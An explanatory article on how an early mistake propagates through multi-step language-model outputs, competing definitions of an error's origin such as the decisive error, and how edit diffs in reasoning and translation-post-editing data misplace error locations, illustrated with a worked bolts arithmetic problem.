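# Root-cause and downstream edits in multi-step model outputs

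## How one early mistake spreads, and what an edit records

Large language models often answer a question in several steps, and a mistake in an early step can make later ones wrong too. Users correct these answers, and companies and researchers collect the corrections to train further models or to judge the answers. The step a person edits may not be the one where the mistake began. They may correct a wrong conclusion but not the step that caused it, or correct that step and forget to update the conclusion.

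A small sum is enough to show the difficulty. A shop receives 15 crates of 24 bolts. A tenth of the bolts are faulty. The shop packs the good ones in bags of 18 and sells each bag for £5. How much do the bags bring in? The model writes:

1. 15 × 24 = 340 bolts
2. 10% of 340 = 34 faulty bolts
3. 340 − 34 = 306 good bolts
4. 306 ÷ 18 = 17 bags
5. 17 × £5 = £85

The crates hold 360 bolts, so the correct values for steps 2 to 5 are 36, 324, 18 and £90. Every line of the solution ends in a wrong number, but the model made only one wrong inference, in step 1, where it got 340. Steps 2 to 5 follow correctly from that wrong input. Ten per cent of 340 is 34, 340 less 34 is 306, and so on down to £85.

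Step 1 is the *origin*, where the error enters the output. (Researchers define the origin in several competing ways, but they have little to disagree about in a case this simple.) The wrong values in steps 2 to 5 are *downstream symptoms*, which are wrong because they build on the origin. *Propagation* is the spread of the error from the origin into the steps that use its result.

Current frontier models seldom get 15 × 24 wrong, so this example stands in for errors that are harder to spot, such as a misread figure in a contract. As with those errors, a reader who takes the multiplication on trust sees no sign of a mistake, because 340 happens to give whole numbers at every later step. If the model had written 350, step 4 would have given 17.5 bags. The half bag would have made that step, three steps after the origin, the reader's *exposure point*, which is the first step at which a reader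 or checker can see that something is wrong.

### Five ways to correct the answer

Suppose five people each correct the solution differently. Edit A changes only the final £85 to £90. Edit B corrects all nine wrong numbers in steps 2 to 5 but leaves the 340 in step 1. Edit C changes only the 340 in step 1. Edit D changes all ten wrong numbers. Edit E replaces the solution with a different one: it takes 20 bolts to get 18 good ones, so a crate of 24 fills 1.2 bags, 15 crates fill 18 bags, and 18 × £5 = £90.

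A *diff* is the list of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original output into the edited one. The *edit location* is the set of lines, steps or smaller units that the diff marks as changed.

| Edit | What the diff marks | Final answer | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one number, in step 5 | £90 | steps 1 and 5 are false equations |
| B | nine numbers, in steps 2–5 | £90 | step 1 is false and contradicts step 2 |
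| C | one number, in step 1 | £85 | step 2 contradicts step 1; steps 2–5 keep their wrong values |
| D | ten numbers, in steps 1–5 | £90 | nothing |
| E | nearly the whole text | £90 | nothing |

Edit A corrects the answer but adds an arithmetic error by changing the true equation "17 × £5 = £85" to "17 × £5 = £90". Someone who knew the total from the till but never looked at the working might well make this edit. Edit B leaves "15 × 24 = 340" in place and follows it with "10% of 360 = 36", though no earlier step gives 360. The diff for B marks four of the five steps but not the one where the mistake began.

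After edit C, every line is arithmetically correct, including 15 × 24 = 360 and 10% of 340 = 34. A checker that tests each equation by itself would pass the whole solution, even though the answer would still be £85. The remaining error is that one line gives 360 bolts and another uses 340.

A and B are *downstream edits*: they change one or more symptoms but not the origin. C is an *origin-only edit*. D is a *consistent correction* because it changes the origin and everything that depends on it. D produces a sound text, but its diff is a flat list of ten replacements, three of which replace 340 with 360. The list doesn't distinguish the 340 in step 1 from the copies in steps 2 and 3. The diff for E is even less informative. A diff program matches whatever fragments the two solutions share, such as a 24 or a £5, and lists the rest as deleted and inserted. The 340 is deleted with the text around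 it, and no 360 replaces it. Only C has an edit location that coincides with the origin, and C is the edit that leaves the customer with the wrong answer.

### Tokens, and why anyone trains on edits

Models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or some digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions have a single token for each number of up to three digits. Changing 340 to 360 replaces one token in either case, but edit D replaces thirteen tokens with Qwen's scheme and ten with Llama's. A *step* here is a numbered line, but in several of the experiments below it is any text between two blank lines.

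A model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on the question and all the tokens it has already written. The probability of an answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is the product, over all positions t, of p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}). This procedure never changes an earlier token, so once the model has written "340", every later token depends partly on it. Later tokens also depend on the 15 and the 24 in the question, which is why a model can sometimes carry on as if the 340 were not there.

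Edits are attractive training data because they are easy to collect and each one can be used in several ways. Users of writing and coding assistants fix unsatisfactory output for their own purposes, and the product's log records the results. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of feedback that such a log contains. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate. The original and edited texts form a *preference pair*, two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The size of the diff can serve as a penalty, on the reasoning that an answer that needed more editing was worse.

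The bolts example complicates each of these uses. With edit A, the text to imitate contains "17 × £5 = £90". With edit B, the preferred response still opens with a false product. The edit cost, counted in whole numbers, is 1 for edit A and 10 for edit D, although both people started from the same faulty answer. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that a user may only partly improve a response, and they give this as a reason to learn from the preference instead of imitating the edited text. What a model learns from an edit that leaves the original mistake uncorrected is a separate question.

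Paid annotators are the other source. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of people wrote feedback on model responses, and a separate group edited the responses to follow it and summarized their changes. The collection covers 14,461 original responses. The project left out responses that most annotators had found perfect, and those they had found not helpful at all, since those would have needed a complete rewrite. This excludes many cases where we would expect something like edit E. The remaining edits keep most of the original's tokens, so it at least makes sense to ask which changed token was the origin.

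### Evidence that errors spread

The bolts are an invented example, but an early and much-cited paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), tested whether real errors behave this way. It used three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether some US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time, before any working. When that answer was wrong, the models went on to generate a justification for it. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677.

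The researchers then took the false claim out of the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In some sense, the models had the knowledge to avoid these claims but wrote them anyway to support an earlier token. The percentages may slightly overstate how well the models recognize their false claims, since the right reply to each check was some form of "no", and a model biased towards "no" would score well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer sharply reduced the number of wrong answers, but in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, the reasoning contained a snowballed claim of this kind.

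This error spreads differently from the one in the bolts example. There, the model calculated correctly after writing 340, so an editor who corrects that number can work out what every later line should say. GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and then gave a false factorisation. The factorisation stays false even if an editor changes "No" to "Yes", and it can't be repaired, so the editor has to delete it.

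Those models are long out of date, and the habit may fade as models grow. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). The models wrote freely in response to factual prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search then split each response into single claims and labelled each one as supported or not. The measure is relative risk, which is the chance of a false claim directly after a false one divided by the chance of one directly after a true one. A value of 1 would mean that a claim is equally likely to be false whether the claim before it was true or false.

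Across all responses, the relative risk rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. These figures may not reflect propagation, because a model that has no information about a topic will write one false claim after another even if none of them causes the next. To control for this, Chakrabarti repeated the calculation on only the "mixed" responses, those with at least one true and one false claim, where the model evidently had some information about the topic.

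| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim (mixed) | False after a false claim (mixed) | Relative risk (mixed) | Relative risk (all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The effect is smaller with the control but doesn't disappear. The control is probably incomplete, because a response with nine false claims and one true one still counts as mixed. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same detail, so a model that lacks information about someone's schooling may get both the university and the year wrong without either mistake causing the other.

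The paper's subtitle says hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, which is true of the ratio between the two chances in the table. Larger models make fewer false claims, and they are less likely to make one after either a true claim or a false one. The ratio rises because the chance after a true claim falls faster. The difference between the two chances is 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for the other three, so by that measure the effect stops growing at 1.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that has just made a false claim is about as likely to make another as a 1.7-billion-parameter model is to make one after a true claim.

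Factual prose differs from a worked calculation, and Chakrabarti leaves reasoning chains and code out of scope. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a task closer to the bolts problem, in which the model keeps a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number, and at every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total so far. They score a turn as correct if the addition is correct, even if the previous total was wrong. By that rule, steps 2 to 5 of the bolts solution would all count as correct, so the score measures new mistakes and not inherited ones.

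They then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and examined its reply at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters were susceptible. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, likewise report that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next in puzzles where a model must keep track of an exact state. However, Sinha and colleagues found no such effect in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each reply, even when every earlier total in the history was wrong.

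### When the error does not spread

Several experiments with inserted errors agree with that exception. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that the model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, falsified one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The false step led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems like the one about bolts, compared with 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. But when Jia and Mu falsified numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong, so false numbers are not always harmless.

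On the easy problems, the model continued with the right values in 94.5% of cases without commenting on the false step. In the bolts example, the text would be "15 × 24 = 340" followed by a calculation from 360, which is the same text that edit B produces, but without an editor.

Models can also produce a mismatch between working and answer like the one in Edit A. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of reasoning models, which write out long working before a separate final answer. For three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, the working reached a wrong value but the final answer was right in 55 to 78% of grade-school problems. Such a mismatch is therefore not proof that a person edited the text.

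von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reach a similarly hopeful result with nine open reasoning models, which mostly recovered from seven kinds of disturbance. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. Recovery had a price, since irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the working by more than 200%.

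These results are less reassuring than the percentages suggest, because all three experiments insert an error the model did not make, and two of them use only problems the model had already shown it could solve. A model makes its own errors where it is weak. Phan and colleagues also ran the same models without inserted errors. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model then gave wrong working and a wrong answer on 15.6% of the grade-school problems, and reached the right answer despite wrong working on 1.9%. In every other pairing of model and problem set, such recoveries occurred on less than 1% of problems.

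In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, with human checks, to label each segment of a small reasoning model's attempts at competition mathematics. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning first became invalid fell within the first 30% of the text. After such a point, the model typically continued at length, reasoning plausibly and consistently from its wrong premise. In 43.5% of the failed attempts, exactly one segment was labelled invalid. These attempts have a single place to correct, and it usually comes long before the wrong answer that would prompt a reader to make an edit. The model studied has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact shares may not carry over to larger ones.

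## Deciding which step is the origin

Anyone asked where the bolts solution went wrong would point to step 1. People disagree more about longer outputs, partly because they define the origin differently. Small changes to the example show how four of these definitions differ.

### Four definitions

The *first false step* is the earliest step that contains an untrue statement. In the bolts solution this is step 1, since 15 × 24 is not 340. A step counts as false here even if only part of it is untrue. Step 2 is therefore also false, because its equation, 10% of 340 = 34, is true but its claim that 34 bolts are faulty is not.

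The *first unjustified step* is the earliest one that does not follow from its premises, which are the question and any earlier steps it uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) draws the distinction needed to find this step, between native and accumulation errors. A step has a native error if it contains a miscalculation or a logical slip, and an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but at least one of its premises is wrong. In the bolts solution, step 1 has a native error and steps 2 to 5 have accumulation errors, so step 1 is also the origin under this definition.

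The *exposure point*, the step where a failure becomes observable, depends on who is reading. Someone who multiplies 15 by 24 sees the mistake in step 1, while a shopkeeper who knows the takings sees it in step 5. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that this step need not be the one that caused the failure, and they use it only as the start of a backward search. A person who edits whatever first looks wrong is treating the exposure point as the origin, although strictly it doesn't define one.

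The *decisive error* is the earliest step for which correcting it and regenerating the later steps turns failure into success. If 340 is changed to 360 in step 1, a competent model that rewrites steps 2 to 5 will reach £90, so step 1 is the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea for teams of *agents*, language models that work through a task by using tools and sending each other messages. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each with one decisive step marked.

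The table applies the definitions to five versions of the solution. In the last version, the model calculates correctly from the question's figure of 24 bolts per crate, but the crates actually hold 20, so the right total is £75, not £90.

| Solution | First false step | First unjustified step | Exposure point for a reader who trusts the arithmetic | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 340 in step 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
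| 350 in step 1, carried through | 1 | 1 | 4 (17.5 bags) | 1 |
| After edit B: 340, then correct values | 1 | 1 | 2 | none, since the answer is right |
| After edit C: 360, then the old values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong crate size in the question | 1 | none | none | 1 or none |

Edit C corrected the origin but created a new one in step 2, where 340 now has no source. In the last row, step 1 is decisive only if the correction may use a fact the model could not have known. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a "feasible" correction, which seems to rule out using such a fact.

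In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions of the origin on 88 failed runs from Who&When. Claude marked the earliest deviation that led to each failure, and people had already marked the decisive step. The two were the same step in 40 runs, and Claude's choice came later in 11. In the other 37, Claude's choice came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. The study doesn't report how often people agreed with Claude's choices, so annotation mistakes may explain some of the differences.

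The same study shows that an early exposure point may help little. Of 95 failed runs, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

### The decisive error, formally

Write a failed output as steps s₁, …, sₙ. Pick a step j and a replacement s′ⱼ for it. Keep s₁ to sⱼ₋₁, insert s′ⱼ, and let the model write everything after it. Call the result R(j, s′ⱼ), and let V be 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, then define the origin k as

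k = min { j : V(R(j, s′ⱼ)) = 1 for some s′ⱼ }.

The definition takes the earliest qualifying step because later steps usually qualify too. In the bolts solution, someone could replace step 2 with "10% of 360 = 36", step 3 with "360 − 36 = 324", or step 4 with "324 ÷ 18 = 18", and the model could reach £90 from any of them. Replacing step 5 with "18 × £5 = £90" always succeeds, whatever went wrong earlier, because nothing is left to regenerate. Without "earliest", the last step of every failed solution would count as a decisive error. Zhu and colleagues treat these later steps as consequences of the first recoverable one.

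Zhang and colleagues' original definition differs from the newer one only in that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness" rather than written again by the model. Under the original wording, correcting the first mistake would always look sufficient, because a second, unrelated mistake further down would be corrected too. If the model regenerates the later actions, it may well repeat the second mistake.

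### Limits on the replacement

The formula is too permissive because it allows any replacement, including one that contains the final answer. Someone could replace step 1 with "a crate fills 1.2 bags, so 15 crates fill 18 bags, which bring in £90". The model would then only have to copy the answer, so the replacement would work wherever the real mistake was. Since the formula takes the smallest j, step 1 would be the origin of every failed solution.

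Zhu and colleagues therefore require a replacement of the same granularity, so that one arithmetic operation replaces another. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose minimal edits to each step. But even a short replacement can add information that the earlier steps don't supply. For example, "10% of 360 = 36" is as short as the step it replaces, but it contains the correct product, 360, while the step above gives 340.

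A stricter rule would require a replacement to follow from the steps before it. After "15 × 24 = 340", the only acceptable step 2 would be "10% of 340 = 34", and so on down to £85. Only step 1 would qualify, so the word "earliest" would be unnecessary. However, a model can legitimately write "15 × 24 is in fact 360, so 36 are faulty", because the question is also a premise, and the rule would have to specify whether that is one step or two.

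The number of replacements tried also needs a limit. *CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements changes the outcome. If each replacement had a 10% chance of changing the outcome for reasons unrelated to the step, five replacements would change it at least once 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Recovery is a rate

Such unrelated successes are common because a model that regenerates the remaining steps may do better the second time. It may also do worse. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs of agent teams three times each, from the start and with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

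They also describe a plain rerun that passed without fixing the original failure. The task was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents never obtained the weather records. The rerun didn't obtain them either, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

One regeneration therefore settles very little. A more careful test regenerates many times and compares two rates. Let rⱼ be the share of successes after replacing step j, and bⱼ the share when step j stays as it was and the model rewrites only what follows. The origin is then

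k = min { j : rⱼ − bⱼ ≥ δ },

where δ is a threshold that the labeller chooses. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses the same comparison to judge attempts at recovery, with two branches that start from an identical state. The average difference between the branches equals the share of cases that the intervention rescues minus the share that it spoils.

Suppose the model gets the multiplication right but swaps two digits in the subtraction:

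1. 15 × 24 = 360 bolts
2. 10% of 360 = 36 faulty bolts
3. 360 − 36 = 342 good bolts
4. 342 ÷ 18 = 19 bags
5. 19 × £5 = £95

The rates below are invented. Each stands for 100 regenerations. Steps 1 and 2 were already right, so their replacements only reword them.

| Step j | Success with step j unchanged (bⱼ) | Success with step j replaced (rⱼ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
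| 2 | 74% | 73% | −1 point |
| 3 | 8% | 96% | 88 points |
| 4 | 5% | 97% | 92 points |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

A labeller who accepts any single success will name step 1, which contains no mistake. A labeller who requires a success rate above 50% will also name step 1, because the model usually gets the subtraction right when it tries again. If the labeller instead requires a difference of at least 50 points from the baseline, steps 3, 4 and 5 qualify, and the earliest of these, step 3, is the correct answer. Comparing with the baseline rules out the steps before the mistake, and choosing the earliest qualifying step rules out the ones after it.

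The number of regenerations also matters. With only ten of each kind, two equal underlying rates near 70% would often appear 20 points apart by chance. The middle column is nearly enough to identify the origin, since success falls from 74% to 8% once the text includes step 3. Looking for that fall requires no replacements, so nobody can introduce extra information through them.

Real baselines vary as much as these invented ones. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) restarted failed runs from steps that contained a local error, once with the step unchanged and once with a correction. For one agent team on grade-school mathematics, 49.4% of the corrected runs and 42.1% of the unchanged runs succeeded. Chance could explain that difference. For the same kind of team on multiple-choice exam questions, corrections raised success from 1% to 42%. Without the baseline, the two results would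 have looked similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections for other models' runs, so some of the large gain on the exam questions may come from what a stronger model added.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested the method of finding the earliest step whose repair corrects the answer on errors they had planted. Their agent answers a question through several document searches. They falsified a fact in the results of one search, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. A diagnostic program then repaired one search at a time, starting with the earliest, and stopped when the answer was right. With regeneration after each repair, the program identified the altered search in 92% of cases when the error was in the first search, but in only 14% of 51 cases when it was in the second.

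We would expect this if fresh continuations often succeed without any repair, because the program would then blame whichever search it repairs first. But the researchers ran no control with nothing repaired, so this explanation is unconfirmed. When they held all the other searches fixed instead of regenerating them, accuracy for errors in the second search rose to 59%. But when the later steps are held fixed, the answer stays wrong even after the true origin is corrected, as with edit C, so the origin appears to make no difference.

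### Several origins, or none

Suppose the model writes 340 in step 1 and also misreads the price as £6, ending with 17 × £6 = £102. Either mistake alone makes the answer wrong. If the misreading was a one-off, correcting step 1 and regenerating gives the correct £90, and step 1 is the decisive error. If the model misreads the price every time, the same correction gives £108. Only replacing step 5 then succeeds, so by the formula, step 5 is the decisive error, even though the 340 in step 1 is also wrong. The origin therefore depends on how reliably the model repeats its second mistake, even when the text is the same.

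Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of their 95 failed runs. For this reason, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) criticizes tests that change a single step, and predicts a set of steps instead. In the example, the set would be steps 1 and 5. In *AgentEval* (2026), 41% of the wrong attributions came from independent errors that affected the same later step.

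A missing step is harder to locate than a wrong one. Suppose the model leaves out the faulty bolts and writes 15 × 24 = 360, then 360 ÷ 18 = 20 bags, then 20 × £5 = £100. Every equation is true, but the 20 bags in step 2 is a false claim, and the first one. Replacing that step with "10% of 360 = 36 faulty bolts" lets the model recover, so three of the definitions place the origin at step 2. But the model's mistake was leaving out a line between steps 1 and 2. A person would probably correct it by inserting a line there, where the original has no text to mark.

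Sometimes the cause lies outside the output, as with the misstated crate size. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that received it never saw the real question. They also found 25 runs in Who&When where a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these failures to some other agent. Those agents may have made mistakes, but correcting those mistakes might not have prevented the crash.

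An ambiguous question doesn't settle which answer is correct. If the shop "packs the good ones in bags of 18 and sells them for £5 each", "them" could mean the bags or the bolts, so the right total is either £90 or £1,620. If the asker meant the bolts, a solution that ends in £90 has a false last step, even though every step is justified. Someone could equally say that the model went wrong by not asking which was meant.

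Experts disagree about strategy in much the same way. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists, asked to mark every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs, differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst faults a step because they expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts it because they see nothing wrong with writing code first. The researchers deliberately gave the specialists no guidance on what a correct solution looks like, so some of the disagreement comes from the lack of a shared definition.

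Closer instructions seem to help. Two annotators of coding runs for *TrajAudit* (2026), both looking for the earliest decisive error, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But agreement doesn't show that a label is right, and annotators usually cannot rerun the system to find out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those, the agents had abandoned one plan and started another, sometimes several times, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

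The last awkward case is an error that the model repairs. If the model writes 340, corrects it to 360 and then swaps the digits in the subtraction, the first false step is still step 1, but the subtraction causes the wrong total. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human label, people had marked an error that the agents went on to repair, and a different error caused the failure. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of successful runs, so many errors cause no failure.

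### Choosing a definition

If the labels are meant to record whether each step is true, the natural choice is to mark every false step, including those that only inherit an error. A reader who relies on "34 faulty bolts" is misinformed regardless of where the 34 came from. These labels also remain valid when the model changes, and they apply to solutions like the one after edit B, where the answer is right and there is no failure to explain.

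When the goal is to assign blame, the origin is the first unjustified step, so a step that handled bad input correctly is not blamed. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar test, in which a step is the cause if it receives valid input and produces a wrong result, unless a later step corrects it. The test works less well when one agent instructs another. In their example, a team of agents ignores a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk, and it is unclear whether the planning agent failed to pass the requirement on or the searching agent overlooked it.

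The exposure point is useful for deciding where to show a warning or working out what a person had noticed before making an edit.

The decisive error is the best definition of the origin for choosing where to train, provided that someone measures it against a baseline. In the invented table, a better choice at step 3 raises the chance of success from 8% to 96%, while rewording step 1 gains nothing. But the result holds only for the model that writes the continuation. If a model recovered from "15 × 24 = 340" as reliably as Gemma-2-9B did from false steps in Jia and Mu's easy problems, the baseline at step 1 would be about 95%, and correcting the step could add at most five points. Step 1 would then no longer be the origin under that definition, although it would still be false.

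## What people change when they correct text

People who correct an answer change what bothers them, and they rarely have a definition of the error's origin in mind. Machine translation has the longest record of comparing such changes with actual errors, because translators routinely correct machine output (*post-editing*) and researchers have published collections of their corrections since 2014. In these collections, the diff usually marks many correct words and sometimes misses incorrect ones.

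### Turning an edit into word labels

Many of the collections use a program to label each word of the machine translation as OK or BAD. The program aligns the translation with its post-edited version and looks for the shortest possible diff. Unchanged words get OK, and words that the editor deleted or replaced get BAD.

In *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this for a widely used collection of eleven language pairs. They also labelled the gaps between words, marking a gap BAD where the editor had inserted something. A second alignment links the translation to the source text, and a source word is labelled BAD if the editor removed its translation. These source labels are meant to show which source words caused the errors, so they are an early attempt to trace an edit back to something like its origin.

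Applied to the bolts solution after edit B, the same rule would label the original 340 in step 1 as OK.

The rule is still in use. In *INDICQE-APE*, Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) combined older collections, mostly for Indian languages, and used the rule to label 40,685 segments that had post-edits but no word labels. They checked this on segments that already had labels, and the rule reproduced those labels almost exactly (a Matthews correlation of 0.963, where 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the rule faithfully, but not that the words labelled BAD are wrong.

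To find that out, researchers have to ask people to mark the errors directly. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) did this for the Estonian–English and Romanian–English test sentences in MLQE-PE. Three annotators scored each translation and highlighted exactly the words needed to justify the score. A word counted as an error if most of them highlighted it. *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) had translators mark errors in MLQE-PE's English–German and English–Chinese sentences, and reassigned each sentence until two translators agreed.

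| Language pair | BAD words, from post-edits | Words marked directly as errors | Changed words that nobody's final marks include, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 26% | 18% | 31% |
| Romanian–English | 22% | 13% | 41% |
| English–German | 28% | 10% | 66% |
| English–Chinese | 54% | 17% | 69% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the Romanian–English set, at most 13 of every 22 changed words were marked as errors, so at least 41% were not. This minimum assumes that editors changed every marked word, and the true share is higher if they left some alone.

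Some of the gap comes from the instructions. A majority vote drops any word that only one annotator highlighted, and Yang and colleagues told their translators to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation, so a stricter reader would have marked more. But post-editors follow their own standard of what needs changing, and a diff doesn't record that standard.

### One error, several changes

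The Eval4NLP organizers attribute the extra BAD words partly to grammar and phrasing, because correcting one error may mean changing several related words. The alignment makes this worse. In one of their examples, the machine wrote "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and the editor changed it to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two highlighted "Austria" and "in". The labels from the post-edit mark every word as BAD, including "Serbian" and "20", which the editor kept.

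This happens because the alignment program doesn't count moving a phrase as an edit. Counting the comma as a word, the shortest diff for this sentence has 12 edits, and more than one diff is that short. The program can replace all ten words and insert two more, or it can keep "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" and change everything around them. These diffs label those three words differently, so an edit location taken from a diff depends on how the program chooses between equally short diffs.

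When an error changes the meaning, people who mark it directly can flag more text than the post-edit labels do. In one translation, which had the Zaporizhian Hetman "bumped" on hooks instead of impaled, Yang and colleagues' translators marked the whole clause, while the post-edit labels covered only scattered words in it.

### Changes where nothing was wrong

Many edits don't correct errors. Yang and colleagues' translators found nothing to mark in 499 of 1,000 English–Chinese sentences, but only five sentences had no BAD words under the post-edit labels. For English–German, the figures were 468 and 78. Editors had often chosen a better synonym or moved a phrase to improve the style.

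How much editing is stylistic depends on the text and the editors' instructions. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied English–Sinhala translations whose editors were free to improve the style. GPT-5.2 classified 200 edits to literary passages and labelled 49.5% of them purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked the classification on 100 of the passages and agreed with each other fairly well. In news, most edits fixed punctuation and spelling.

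Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared correcting with marking more directly. Ten participants, most of them translation students, worked on English–German translations of TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100. Correcting took about five times as long as marking, and participants changed more than twice as many words as they marked, although the sentences in the two conditions were of similar quality. They changed something in nearly every sentence they corrected, leaving only 0.29% unedited, but left 26.2% of sentences unmarked when they were marking.

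One of their examples shows several kinds of change in a five-word sentence. The machine translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The error is "dicker", which means thick as in a thick slice, and replacing it with "dichter" (dense) would have been enough. The editor wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which also replaces the plain "war" (was) with a longer phrase. That phrase takes a different grammatical case, so "ein" had to become "einen" and the adjective needed a new ending. Three of the five original words are labelled BAD. The editor changed "dicker" because it was wrong, "war" as a matter of taste, and "ein" only because "war" had changed.

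Direct marks also have faults. Participants could not mark a missing word, such as the "ordinarily" that one translation dropped, and some asked for a way to do so. The Eval4NLP annotators could instead highlight the untranslated word in the source. Participants also agreed less about the share of each sentence that was wrong when marking (0.20) than when correcting (0.54), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, likewise warn that evaluations based on a single annotator are brittle. The shares in the table above are therefore better evidence about the general size of the gap than about any particular word.

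Some projects now collect both error locations and corrections. The annotators for *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) highlighted the errors before submitting a minimal correction, so researchers don't have to guess the error location from the edit.

### A small edit can fix a grave error

The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how bad the error was. MLQE-PE contains a Chinese translation of "He wakes up in a cage, and enjoys rubbing the rusted bars" that mistranslates "bars" as a pub. Annotators gave the translation 33 out of 100, but the edit rate, roughly the number of edits per word, was only 0.33, because replacing one word repairs the meaning. The editor also replaced one Chinese word for "rub" with another, so even this diff is not confined to the error.

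In the reverse case, a literal but accurate translation of "The two battled to a standstill and eventually rendered one another comatose" scored 73, but the editor rewrote it so thoroughly that the edit rate was 1.00. Across the English–Chinese test sentences, the correlation between quality score and edit rate was only −0.21, where −1 would mean that worse translations always got proportionally more editing. For Romanian–English it was −0.76, so edit size does track quality in some collections.

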